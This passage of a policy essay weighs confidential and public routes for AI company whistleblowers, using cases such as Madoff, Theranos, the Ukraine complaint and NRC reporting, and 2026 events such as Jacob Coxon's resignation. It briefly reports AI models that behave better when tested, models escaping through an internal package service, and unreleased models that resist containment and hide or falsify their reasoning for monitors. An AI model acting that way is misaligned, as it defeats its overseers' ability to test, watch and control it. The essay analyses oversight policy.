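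In the model, an insider who averages their own estimate with that of one equally good, independent expert misjudges 8% of cases instead of 16%. The real gain is probably smaller, because the expert sees only a general question. An expert can easily say whether it is dangerous for an AI model to behave better when it detects that it is being tested, but how dangerous this is in a particular AI model depends on results the insider can't share.

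Psst.org offers what it calls a digital safe, where an insider can deposit an encrypted account of a problem and either ask for help immediately or wait to see whether someone else at the company raises something similar. Its lawyers look for overlaps and discuss the options with the people involved. Using lawyers matters because the trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to an attorney but not to a charity's other staff. SB 53 does not list Psst.org or AIWI among its recipients.

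Both organisations campaign for whistleblowers, so their advice may lean towards speaking up. This is a mild worry in a workplace where fear already discourages people from doing so.

An ombudsperson is a neutral party who hears complaints in confidence, explains the options and, if the person agrees, raises the matter informally with someone who can fix it. Many universities and some large companies employ one. Ombudspersons normally avoid formal investigations and keep few records, so they have little to hand over if a manager asks who complained. But SB 53 may not protect reports to an ombudsperson who has no authority to investigate or correct problems. An AI company that appoints one should probably state in its policy that talking to the ombudsperson counts as a protected report.

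### Holding a report until a second one arrives

Psst.org's matching is a form of *information escrow*, which Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic described in *Information Escrows* (2012). Their main example is sexual harassment. The first person to accuse a powerful colleague takes most of the risk, so victims may each wait for someone else to go first. Under their proposal, a victim files a complaint with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only if an agreed number of people complain about the same person. This way nobody has to go first, and the authority receives complaints that support one another. Callisto, a nonprofit, built a similar matching system for American college students.

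An ordinary channel screens each report on its own. An escrow begins to pool them, because it passes nothing to the recipient until at least two people have separately decided that something is wrong. The earlier model gives a rough idea of the effect of releasing reports after the second one.

| People who know | Would-be reporters whom fear stops | Good warnings released | Harmful disclosures released |
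|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | None | nearly 100% | 49% |
| Ten | Half | 96% | 19% |
| Ten | Four in five | 52% | 4% |
| Two | None | 71% | 2.5% |
| Two | Four in five | 3% | 0.1% |
| One | Any share | 0% | 0% |

When ten people know and nobody is afraid to report, requiring two reports still lets through about half of harmful disclosures, and the recipient would do better to wait for six. When most people are afraid, two reports are much stronger evidence than one, because two reports are about fourteen times as likely for a good warning as for a harmful disclosure.

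The escrow also helps if it makes people less afraid. If fear stops four in five insiders from reporting directly, at least one of the ten will report 84% of good warnings and 28% of harmful disclosures. If the promise that they won't be reporting alone reassures enough of them that fear stops only half, the escrow releases 96% of good warnings and 19% of harmful ones. Nobody has measured how much an escrow would change the behaviour of AI company staff, and this advantage depends entirely on that.

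Escrows work badly for warnings that few people could give. If one engineer ran the test and nobody else saw the results, a strict escrow will hold the warning forever. Even when two people know, fear can make a match very unlikely. Warnings also lose value while they wait. At the 10% monthly loss assumed earlier, a warning whose match arrives after six months has lost nearly half its value. An escrow could limit the damage by letting each insider set a date on which the report goes forward alone. It could also ask at the start how many other people know, because an insider who is the only one shouldn't use an escrow.

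Matching is also harder for AI dangers than for harassment, where two complaints name the same person. Two engineers might describe one failure in different terms, or use the same terms for different failures, so the intermediary needs experts to read the reports. Even reports that match may not be independent, since two people can rely on the same faulty test summary or agree to file together. The intermediary would also hold secrets from several competing companies, making it a target for thieves and subpoenas.

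### The aviation model

American aviation has run a confidential channel between staff and a regulator for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, which took the report seriously and warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

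The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over receiving the reports. NASA knows a lot about flying and can't punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the programme, which is called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA a report of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may contact the person with questions. NASA then returns the part of the form with the person's name, date-stamped as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. When a report points to a hazard such as a misleading chart, NASA alerts whoever can correct it. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. It has collected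 more than two million in all and sent thousands of alerts.

FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes, which NASA refers to the authorities with names attached. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a person who filed a report within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension, though the finding goes on the record. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and if the FAA has not found that person in violation during the previous five years.

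Some of this would carry over to AI quite easily. Like NASA, CAISI is a technical agency with no power to punish, and it could return reporters' names and keep no copy. Alerts might be especially valuable, because other developers may well use the kind of internal package service through which OpenAI's models escaped. An engineer who had noticed the weakness in June could have reported it, and CAISI could have told every large developer to check such services without naming OpenAI or describing the flaw.

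People who report AI problems would be much less anonymous than pilots, because only ten people may have worked on a given test, whereas tens of thousands of pilots might have flown into a given airport. NASA can publish most of its reports because they seldom contain trade secrets, but a useful report about an unreleased model usually would, so outside researchers could not search an AI database for patterns in the same way. With only a handful of companies, there would also be far fewer reports to compare. CAISI might receive two complaints about one model, which would be much weaker evidence of a problem than a hundred complaints about one runway.

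The immunity wouldn't transfer without new law. The regulator could promise not to punish pilots, who feared it, but AI insiders mostly fear their employers, and no promise from CAISI can stop a company from dismissing someone or withholding shares. Legislators would have to prohibit companies from retaliating, as SB 53 does for covered employees who report to a federal authority.

Pilots and airlines also share a strong interest in avoiding crashes, so the system is good at finding hazards that everyone wants to fix. But if a warning says that a company is knowingly releasing a dangerous model, alerting the company would tell its managers nothing new. When an airline ignores a hazard, NASA can take it to the FAA, which can ground the aircraft, but CAISI has no such regulator to turn to.

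## How to tell whether a confidential channel acts or buries

A regulator or board that is checking a warning can be as silent as one that has shelved it, so anyone choosing where to send a warning needs signs of action they can see without reading the confidential files.

### Four tests

Outsiders can judge most channels by how long the recipient takes to act on a report, whether it tells the reporter the outcome, whether it can demand evidence or force changes, and whether it publishes aggregate figures.

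Speed matters because a warning loses value with delay, by 10% a month in the earlier model. Action should be counted from the first step that could change the recipient's mind, such as interviewing the reporter or asking a third party for records, rather than from an automatic acknowledgement.

When a recipient explains its decision, the reporter can check it for mistakes, and may be the only outsider who can. Published figures matter more to people who haven't reported yet, since they have no case of their own to judge the channel by.

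| Test | A channel that weighs warnings | A channel that stores them |
|---|---|---|
| Time from report to first action | Days or weeks, and less for urgent reports | Months, or nothing beyond an acknowledgement |
| Telling the reporter the outcome | A decision with reasons, and a chance to reply | Silence, or "under review" without end |
| Power to compel evidence or change | Uses it, and checks the company's answers elsewhere | Lacks it, or accepts the company's own account |
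| Aggregate figures | Reports received, closed and confirmed, and the age of open ones | None, or a total without outcomes |

A channel can pass some of these tests and still bury a warning. In the best-documented case, the channel had ample legal power and opened an investigation within months.

### Bernard Madoff and the Securities and Exchange Commission

Harry Markopolos was an outsider who worked for a Boston investment firm that wanted to match the steady returns of Bernard Madoff, a New York financier. He concluded that nobody could earn those returns honestly and suspected a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

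*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) is the official account that the SEC's inspector general gave the Senate. The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff between June 1992 and his confession in December 2008. One came from Markopolos, who submitted versions of it in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. In the last version, he listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

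The SEC responded to these complaints with two investigations and three examinations, including an investigation it opened in 2006 after Markopolos's last complaint. But the staff spent most of that investigation on side issues, such as whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser. They turned down Markopolos's offers of more evidence. When a report from an industry regulator showed that Madoff held no options on a date they had asked about, they did not follow up. A different team drafted a request for independent trading data but never sent it, on the grounds that the reply would take too long to review. Kotz's expert thought the data would have exposed the fraud.

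The SEC also had the power to get records from anyone, but it kept going back to Madoff. In 1992 its examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for the industry, but got them from Madoff instead. In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices ran almost identical examinations without knowing about each other, until Madoff told one of them. An insider can therefore learn little from a recipient's legal powers unless the recipient regularly uses them.

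Kotz found no sign that senior officials interfered or that a personal connection influenced the work. The staff were inexperienced, and those who handled Markopolos's last complaint disbelieved it almost from the start. In the earlier model's terms, they made large errors but had no stake that gave them a reason to set a high bar for acting. Insiders who worry about a corrupt recipient should probably worry at least as much about an honest one who doesn't understand the subject.

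Publicity didn't stop Madoff's fraud either. In 2001 two articles in reputable publications questioned his returns. The SEC knew of both, but its examiners did not evaluate them properly, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). The fraud ended because the financial crisis led clients to ask for more money than Madoff had.

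The confidential channel may even have made things worse. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz concluded that this encouraged more people to invest. After a shallow inquiry, an AI company could likewise tell customers that the authorities had looked into a model and found nothing.

Kotz's draft recommendations seem to describe what the SEC had been missing. They called for the SEC to set timelines for vetting tips, interview the people behind credible ones, and have someone experienced in the subject review a tip before dropping it. The SEC would also record why it did or didn't act on each tip, and who decided.

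### Theranos and the laboratory regulator

Erika Cheung had worked in the laboratory of Theranos, which claimed to run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. On 19 September 2015 she wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that certifies clinical laboratories, about unreliable tests and ignored quality checks. Inspectors arrived within days. The *Wall Street Journal* published John Carreyrou's first article on the company in mid-October, so it can't have caused the inspection.

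The official record fits this order of events. The letter in which CMS proposed sanctions describes the visit as a "recertification and complaint survey" and gives 20 November 2015 as the end of its onsite part. The visit was therefore both a routine renewal and a response to a complaint. The renewal might eventually have brought inspectors to the laboratory without a complaint, but a complaint would have told them where to look.

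Fortune (2016) reported that in late January 2016 CMS told Theranos its practices put patients in "immediate jeopardy" and gave it ten days to respond. In a statement carried in KQED's *Government Says Theranos Lab Problems Pose Immediate Jeopardy to Patients*, the company replied that CMS had made no findings on several allegations in the press, including a complaint to CMS about deleted quality-control data. That doesn't mean CMS rejected those allegations, because an agency that has found a danger to patients doesn't need to rule on every one. On 18 March CMS rejected the laboratory's corrections. Dark Daily (2016) reports that CMS's letter proposed revoking the laboratory's licence and imposing a two-year ban. Theranos later said it would not own or operate a clinical laboratory for two years, according to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*.

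CMS began its inspection within days, found danger after about four months and proposed closing the laboratory after about six. Its inspectors understood blood tests, and it had the legal power to withdraw the company's certificate. No AI regulator in the United States has a comparable power over a model.

The newspaper warned patients and doctors before CMS did. It published its first article about three months before CMS sent the letter on immediate jeopardy, and it reported the inspectors' findings the day before that letter. The two routes also overlapped. Cheung had already spoken to Carreyrou when she wrote to CMS, and Theranos knew that he was asking questions. Regulators who expect a critical article have a reason to hurry, so the case is good evidence that a confidential report can work, but weaker evidence that it would have worked as quickly without a reporter investigating.

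### The Ukraine complaint

In August 2019 a member of the US intelligence community complained in confidence about President Trump's July call to the president of Ukraine. Federal law gives the inspector general 14 days to decide whether a complaint about an "urgent concern" in intelligence work appears credible. The director of national intelligence then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees of Congress.

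| Date in 2019 | In the confidential process | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | Inspector general receives the complaint | Nothing |
| 26 August | Inspector general finds it credible and sends it to the acting director | Nothing |
| 2 September | The acting director's seven days run out | Nothing |
| 9 September | Inspector general tells the House committee that a complaint exists | Nothing |
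| 13 September | The director's lawyer tells Congress that no law requires disclosure | Committee chairman announces a subpoena |
| 17 September | Inspector general reports an impasse | Nothing |
| 18 September | No change | *Washington Post* reports that it concerns Trump and a foreign leader |
| 19 September | Closed briefing for the committee | Committee publishes the inspector general's letters |
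| 25–26 September | Members of Congress read the complaint | A redacted version comes out |

The timetable alone was not enough to get the complaint released. The acting director, Joseph Maguire, consulted the Justice Department, which concluded that the complaint fell outside the law, and he withheld it. The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (2019), Michael Atkinson, told the committee on 9 September that this departed from past practice, since earlier directors had passed on even complaints that didn't qualify. Eight days later Atkinson wrote that he considered himself bound by the decision and had no permission to reveal even the general subject. He thought the episode might show "a gap in the law".

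The missed deadline showed when the withholding began, and a separate rule required the inspector general to tell Congress when he and the director could not settle a dispute. The director could withhold the contents from the committee but could not hide that he was doing so. The committee's chairman, Adam Schiff, asked for information on 10 September, the day after the first letter (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2019).

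Publicity then led to the complaint's release. Courthouse News dates the first account of the complaint's subject to the *Post*'s report on 18 September, and the text came out eight days later. On 24 September the complainant also gave formal notice of wanting to contact the committee directly, as Schiff (2019) acknowledged. It is hard to say what would have happened without the press, but without the inspector general's notice, Congress would probably not have known what to ask for.

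McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019), three leading House Republicans, objected that the allegations rested on press reports and speculation. Even if they were right, the inspector general legally had to decide only whether the complaint appeared credible, and the committees were to judge whether it was true. Even a weak complaint, sent on time, would have reached a few dozen members of Congress in confidence. Withholding it probably made a public fight more likely.

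The complainant had weak legal protection. Atkinson pointed out that Maguire's personal assurance against reprisals was no substitute for protection that a court could enforce. Inspectors general across the government later warned that the Justice Department's opinion could have a "chilling effect", according to Government Executive's *IGs Unite Against Justice Legal Opinion* (2019).

SB 53 has nothing similar for reports to California's attorney general. It sets no deadline for deciding whether a warning is credible, and it doesn't require a second official to tell the Legislature when one goes unanswered.

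### Who finds corporate fraud

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they may be unusual. For *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales collected all the reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had exposed each one.

In a 2007 version of the paper, Dyck and colleagues credited employees with uncovering 19% of the fraud cases, industry regulators with 16%, the media with 14%, auditors with 14% and the SEC with 6%. Together, industry regulators and the SEC found 22%, more than the media did. Industry regulators also found far more than the SEC, even though fraud was the SEC's job, which suggests that knowing the industry matters a great deal.

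Dyck and colleagues found that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts, people with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35% of the cases. Afterwards they found slightly more than half. Paying people who expose frauds against the government affected detection without producing more frivolous lawsuits. The prospect of a better reputation motivated few people except journalists, and journalists only in large cases. An insider at a leading AI company could probably interest a reporter, but one at a small supplier might not.

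These shares cover only the frauds that somebody exposed. If the SEC had ignored a hundred accurate tips, the frauds that nobody else revealed would be missing from the data. So would any problem that a regulator quietly stopped before it became a fraud. The headline shares also count employees as one group, whether they went to a regulator or to a newspaper.

*When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2021) measured the effect of the press more directly. It matched newspaper closures with penalty records from 44 agencies, covering 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 facilities between 2000 and 2017. In the three years after a local paper closed, violations at nearby facilities rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%.

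The data contain only violations that an agency caught. If newspapers also gave agencies leads, agencies would catch fewer violations after a closure, so the true rise in misconduct may be larger than measured. But newspapers tend to close in places with economic problems, and struggling facilities may break more rules for that reason alone. The results also come from factories and local papers, whereas the national press covers the leading AI companies closely.

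The study suggests that regulators alone did not make up for the missing reporters. The press seems to deter misconduct at a company even in years when it publishes nothing about that company, so a confidential channel may work partly because the company knows the warning could go to a newspaper next.

### A regulator that publishes its figures

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has taken warnings from power-plant workers for decades and reports on them in detail. Its rules, set out in *Management of Allegations* (2024), come close to meeting the four tests. A review board normally meets within 30 days of receiving a report, or sooner if there is an urgent danger, to judge how serious it is and assign the work. The person who sent the report normally gets an acknowledgement within 30 days and a status letter at least every 180 days. If the case is still open after six months, the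 board usually meets again, then about every four months.

At the end, the NRC sends the person who raised the concerns a letter with the facts, its evaluation and its conclusion on each one. If that person objects, the board must meet again, and the NRC normally replies within 30 days. Under a procedure like this, Markopolos could have told the SEC in writing that it had investigated the wrong question.

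These are targets, and actual times may be longer. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 says an investigation can take up to a year. The NRC's investigators concluded 62 cases in the year to September 2025 and cut the average length of a case by 18%, but a worker can't tell from that percentage how many months to expect.

The NRC received 261 reports in 2024, against 268 the year before. It had confirmed 18% of the reactor reports and 39% of those about other users of nuclear material, although some cases were still open. The NRC also posts monthly tables of reports received, open and confirmed. Its *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* lists each plant's open cases by the year they arrived, so anyone can see that a plant has a warning from 2023 still open. Such a table would make it harder for a channel to hide warnings it had left unresolved.

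The counts also prompt further inquiry. At the Saint Lucie plant in Florida, reports from people on the site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Inspectors interviewed 12 people from four departments and found that they felt free to raise concerns. A second evaluation, based on interviews with about 75 people in the operations department, found that senior managers had created an atmosphere in which most operators would not raise nuclear safety concerns with their superiors. At Quad Cities in Illinois, reports rose from three to 11, and interviews with 179 people indicated that the workplace was healthy enough.

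Of these channels, the NRC's comes closest to pooling reports. The agency started from a few reports, then asked people who had not written in. It could do this because its inspectors can enter plants and because it had figures from other years and other plants for comparison. But a small sample can easily miss the department with the problem, as the first inspection at Saint Lucie did.

The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has criticised the NRC for sending workers' reports back to the plant operator to investigate. POGO calls this an inherent conflict of interest and notes that the NRC can subpoena evidence itself. Under NRC rules, staff should ask the operator for information where appropriate, but they must also record their own evaluation of its answer. The SEC's failure with Madoff supports POGO's concern. An agency with little AI expertise would be even more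 tempted to ask the developer whether the warning was right.

### The warnings nobody sees

The public knows how the SEC handled Markopolos's warnings because the fraud collapsed and Kotz's office then searched about 3.7 million emails and questioned 122 people. No such search would follow if an official buried a warning about a danger that had not yet caused harm, or if a sensible official stopped a mistaken warning in private. Yet preventing harmful leaks is the main purpose of a confidential channel. Famous cases therefore leave out both successes and failures, and nobody can tell from them which are missing in greater numbers.

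The share of reports that a channel acts on is weak evidence of whether it buries good warnings. In the earlier model, an ordinary reviewer acts on 84% of good warnings and 16% of mistaken ones, and so on between 16% and 84% of all reports, whatever the mix. The reviewer with a stake in the company acts on only 16% of good warnings and almost no mistaken ones, and so on at most 16% of all reports. A channel that acted on 5% of its reports would deserve suspicion, but it might still be working properly if its reviewers were much more accurate than the model's and most of the reports were wrong. The NRC's 18% isn't comparable, because it counts only the reports that the agency confirmed, and the agency looks into many that it doesn't confirm.

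A better remedy is for somebody with clearance to reread a sample of closed files. The NRC helps to do this for the states that regulate nuclear materials in its place. In 2024 review teams examined 13 state programmes that had received 182 reports in a year. They read the files on 85 of those reports and concluded that the states had responded promptly and appropriately. The reviewers may have been lenient because they were judging fellow regulators. Even so, rereading a sample can help reviewers find a buried warning before a disaster and credit the recipient for handling a false alarm well. They can't find warnings that employees were too frightened to send.

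### What can be inferred about AI channels

AI channels have almost no published record, so for now people have to judge them mainly by their rules. SB 53 requires large developers to provide monthly updates, which is more often than the NRC promises, though the updates don't have to include reasons. California's attorney general has used a subpoena in the investigation of OpenAI, but the rules for warnings sent to that office are worse than the NRC's.

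| | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | California's attorney general under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Review board, normally within 30 days | No deadline |
| Telling the reporter | Acknowledgement, status letters, and reasons at the end | No duty |
| Power | Can inspect, subpoena, fine and shut down a plant | Can subpoena and sue over suspected breaches of law |
| Published figures | Monthly, including open and confirmed reports | Yearly from 2027, on reviewed reports from covered employees |

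California's first annual report could show that covered employees use the channel, and perhaps what kinds of danger worry them. The report does not have to cover the office's response, so readers may learn nothing about how quickly the office acted or what resulted. It may also leave out details to protect anonymity. The NRC, for example, publishes no figures for most small workplaces because an employer there could guess who had reported.

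Readers may also expect too many reports. The median American reactor site produced three reports from onsite sources in 2024. If a typical site has about 900 workers, that is one report a year for every 300 people. At that rate, five AI companies with 150 covered employees each, the size used in an earlier example, would together send the attorney general two or three reports a year, and none in about one year in twelve. A zero in the first published count would therefore be only weak evidence that employees distrust the channel, and a count of three would be ordinary.

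Several years of report counts would be more informative, particularly if the attorney general's office also published how many reports it had closed and its median time to first action. Those two figures would be unlikely to identify anyone, and they would let an AI company's employees see whether the office is faster than the press, as the Theranos inspectors were and the SEC never was.

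## When to go public after confidential reporting

An employee can warn both the company and a public authority and still see the dangerous model go on sale, which leaves only the public to warn. The Right to Warn signatories wanted protection for people who go public after other processes have failed. The law on this differs sharply between California, the European Union and Britain.

### What the law protects

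SB 53 does not protect an employee who warns the press about a danger, even an imminent one. LawAI notes that a developer has 24 hours to tell the state about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who learns of the same incident can also tell the state, but has no protected way to tell the people at risk.

California's older law, section 1102.5, leaves one narrow way to go public, because it covers reports to a public body holding a hearing, and many hearings are public. It is unclear whether a city council in another state would count.

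The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 goes much further. Article 15 protects a person who goes public after reporting to a public authority, with or without an internal report, if nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The recipient has seven days to acknowledge the report and then three months to reply, or six months for an authority in justified cases. A person who has reported only internally does not qualify under this rule, however long the company goes without responding.

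The directive also protects people who go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. They are also protected if they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or achieve little, perhaps because someone would destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

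Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that Act, and has applied since 2 August 2026. Before then, the directive covered a warning about AI only if it concerned a breach of another EU law within the directive's scope, such as product safety or data protection rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the proposal would not have changed Article 87 or its starting date. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to employees of the leading developers, have applied since August 2025.

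British law sets no deadline after which a worker may go to the press. A worker who does so must meet the same stricter tests that apply to a report to the AI Security Institute, including that the disclosure is reasonable in the circumstances. A tribunal will consider what the employer has done, or could fairly have been expected to do, about an earlier report. For an "exceptionally serious" failure, the worker need not have told anyone first, but the other tests still apply.

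| | California | EU directive | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a lawful danger? | Yes, for covered employees, if catastrophic | No | Yes, if it threatens anyone's health or safety |
| Going public after an unanswered report | No protection | Protected once the authority's deadline passes without appropriate action | Protected if reasonable |
| Going public at once | No protection | Protected in cases such as imminent danger or likely collusion | Protected if the failure is exceptionally serious and going public is reasonable |

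The British conditions are harder to meet, but the EU directive covers only breaches of EU law. That limit matters less for the most capable models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignores a known danger may therefore be breaking EU law even if no other rule mentions that danger.

### Whether the company has to come first

The philosopher Richard De George gave a well-known defence of trying internal routes first. He argued that an employee may go public about a serious harm after telling a superior and exhausting the other internal routes, up to the board. Going public becomes a duty if the employee also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that publicity will prevent the harm.

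There are good reasons to report confidentially before going public. Managers may know of a fix the employee hasn't heard about, and colleagues accused of negligence deserve a chance to answer before the accusations become public. A company that expects leaks is also likely to share less with its staff, so fewer people could notice the next danger.

The argument against reporting internally first is that it warns the company, exposes the person who made the report and uses up time. Managers who know a complaint is coming can restrict access to test records, prepare an answer and work out whom to watch. The delay may do the most harm, because a company can keep reviewing an objection in good faith until it no longer matters.

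*More likely than not that humanity loses control* (Stan, 2026) reports testimony from Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, about trying to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon. Turner sent Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, a 25-page proposal covering the contract's terms and how to oversee it, but says the company signed before its senior policy staff had finished their review. Google's leaders already knew about the contract, so Turner had no hidden danger to reveal, but an engineer objecting to a release date could easily lose the same way.

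All three objections are much weaker against starting with an authority, which doesn't have to tell the company straight away. EU legislators seem to have accepted this. The Commission's 2018 proposal would generally have required people to report internally first. The final directive only encourages this and lets people go directly to an authority, but they are still normally expected to try an authority before going public.

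Trying a confidential recipient first can also change the insider's mind, and the earlier model gives an idea of how much it should. If good and harmful cases are equally common, an insider who favours speaking is right 84% of the time. If an equally capable, honest and independent reviewer then rejects the warning, the two judgments cancel out and the chance that the warning is good falls to 50%. If the reviewer has a stake in the company and approves the warning only when their estimate is above 2, a rejection lowers the chance only to 82%. If the insider hears nothing because nobody has read the report, the chance shouldn't change at all.

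An employee has a much weaker case for going public if a competent official rejects the warning and explains why than if no one responds. Under the EU directive, a court judges whether the action taken was appropriate, while the Right to Warn letter in practice leaves this to the insider. Insiders can partly guard against judging the response too harshly by writing down, before they report, what answer would settle the matter and by what date.

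### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

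Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure it operates under, but did not call it fake. Coxon thought researchers see the hazards and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make this decision alone.

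The quoted posts make claims about incentives and about what colleagues believe. They don't describe an unreleased model, a failed test or an internal document. In an interview reported in Mills (2026), *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but was worried about what the pressure would lead to. He had been there for four months. His later testimony to the New York City Council was more specific. Stan reports him saying that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. An investigator could check that claim, but Coxon gave no figures that would let the public do so.

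Because Coxon seems to have revealed few secrets, the unilateralist's curse hardly applies to his posts. If he is wrong, people have read a mistaken opinion, which others can answer, but they have not learned how to misuse a model. Whistleblower law would also have done little for him. The EU directive would not have covered the posts because he alleged no breach of law, and his employer could no longer dismiss him because he had already resigned.

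Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) reports that the thread had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as an earlier resignation post by Jan Leike, a safety researcher who left OpenAI. View counts include repeat views and people who scrolled past, so the number of readers was probably much lower.

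The publicity also led other insiders to speak publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that within days the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, agreed that development needed to slow down. A confidential letter to the attorney general could hardly have prompted such public statements. The statements also pool insiders' views, though unevenly, because employees who thought Coxon was wrong had much less reason to post.

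Congress reacted strongly but did not legislate. *AI could kill all humans* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), a Reuters report, describes a broader response than earlier staff warnings received, including from lawmakers who seldom join debates over AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members called for urgent action. But the House had four working days left before the November election, and its Republican leaders did not treat the matter as pressing.

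Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce it the following week. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse), people close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. That probably overstates its role, because Thune was already working on the legislation in July (BNN Bloomberg). On 29 September, three weeks after the posts, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the election.

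Other members were already pushing bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. The part of their letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) cites AI agents that had hacked into public systems and does not mention Coxon, so it is hard to separate the effect of the resignation from the effect of the summer's incidents. Many Democrats promised to act in 2027 if they won a majority. They have since won both houses, but we don't yet know whether they will keep that promise.

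New York City moved sooner, and on 5 October its council heard Coxon in person, along with Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, and considered ten bills. One would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties that AI companies pay after a report, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes the council's speaker, Julie Menin, inviting employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially". Public warnings had therefore helped create another place to report confidentially, though a city council has much less power over a model than a state or federal government.

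### The charge of alarmism

Republican Senator Bernie Moreno cited Coxon and Hubinger in an October letter accusing Amodei of an "alarmist approach". *Panic-inducing* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest in a product while warning that it might lead to their extinction. President Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Coxon also drew criticism from a senior Democrat on a House committee, who told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

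Coxon is a poor fit for some sceptics' suspicion that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful. He told Mills that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but an appeal to slow the industry down is unlikely to raise their price.

The more serious objection is that working at an AI company doesn't make anyone an expert on extinction risk. Insiders know things that outsiders can't, such as how a model behaved in a test or how carefully people review its code. But their estimates of extinction risk also depend on guesses about future technology and politics, where they have less of an advantage. Hubinger's 10% estimate is one person's judgment. The statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is much better evidence, because it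 concerns the work that Hubinger leads. Lawmakers who dismissed the estimate could still have asked Anthropic whether it had a plan.

### What anonymous sources told Axios

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm*, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest unreleased models could be safely released. According to the sources, the models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

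Unlike Coxon's posts, these accounts describe unreleased systems, so they are closer to a disclosure in the sense used here. Customers, investors and legislators learned from them about a problem that nobody outside the companies could have noticed. In response, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and said it had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. An attorney general who received the same accounts could not have told the public any of this without breaking confidence.

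Two dozen anonymous sources are less likely to be outliers than one, who might be the most worried person at the company. But a reporter looking for worried employees will find them, and the article doesn't give the number who declined to talk or disagreed. The sources were people familiar with the debates, so some may not have been employees. They had probably heard many of the same internal discussions, and as in the earlier model, a large group whose errors overlap can be confidently wrong.

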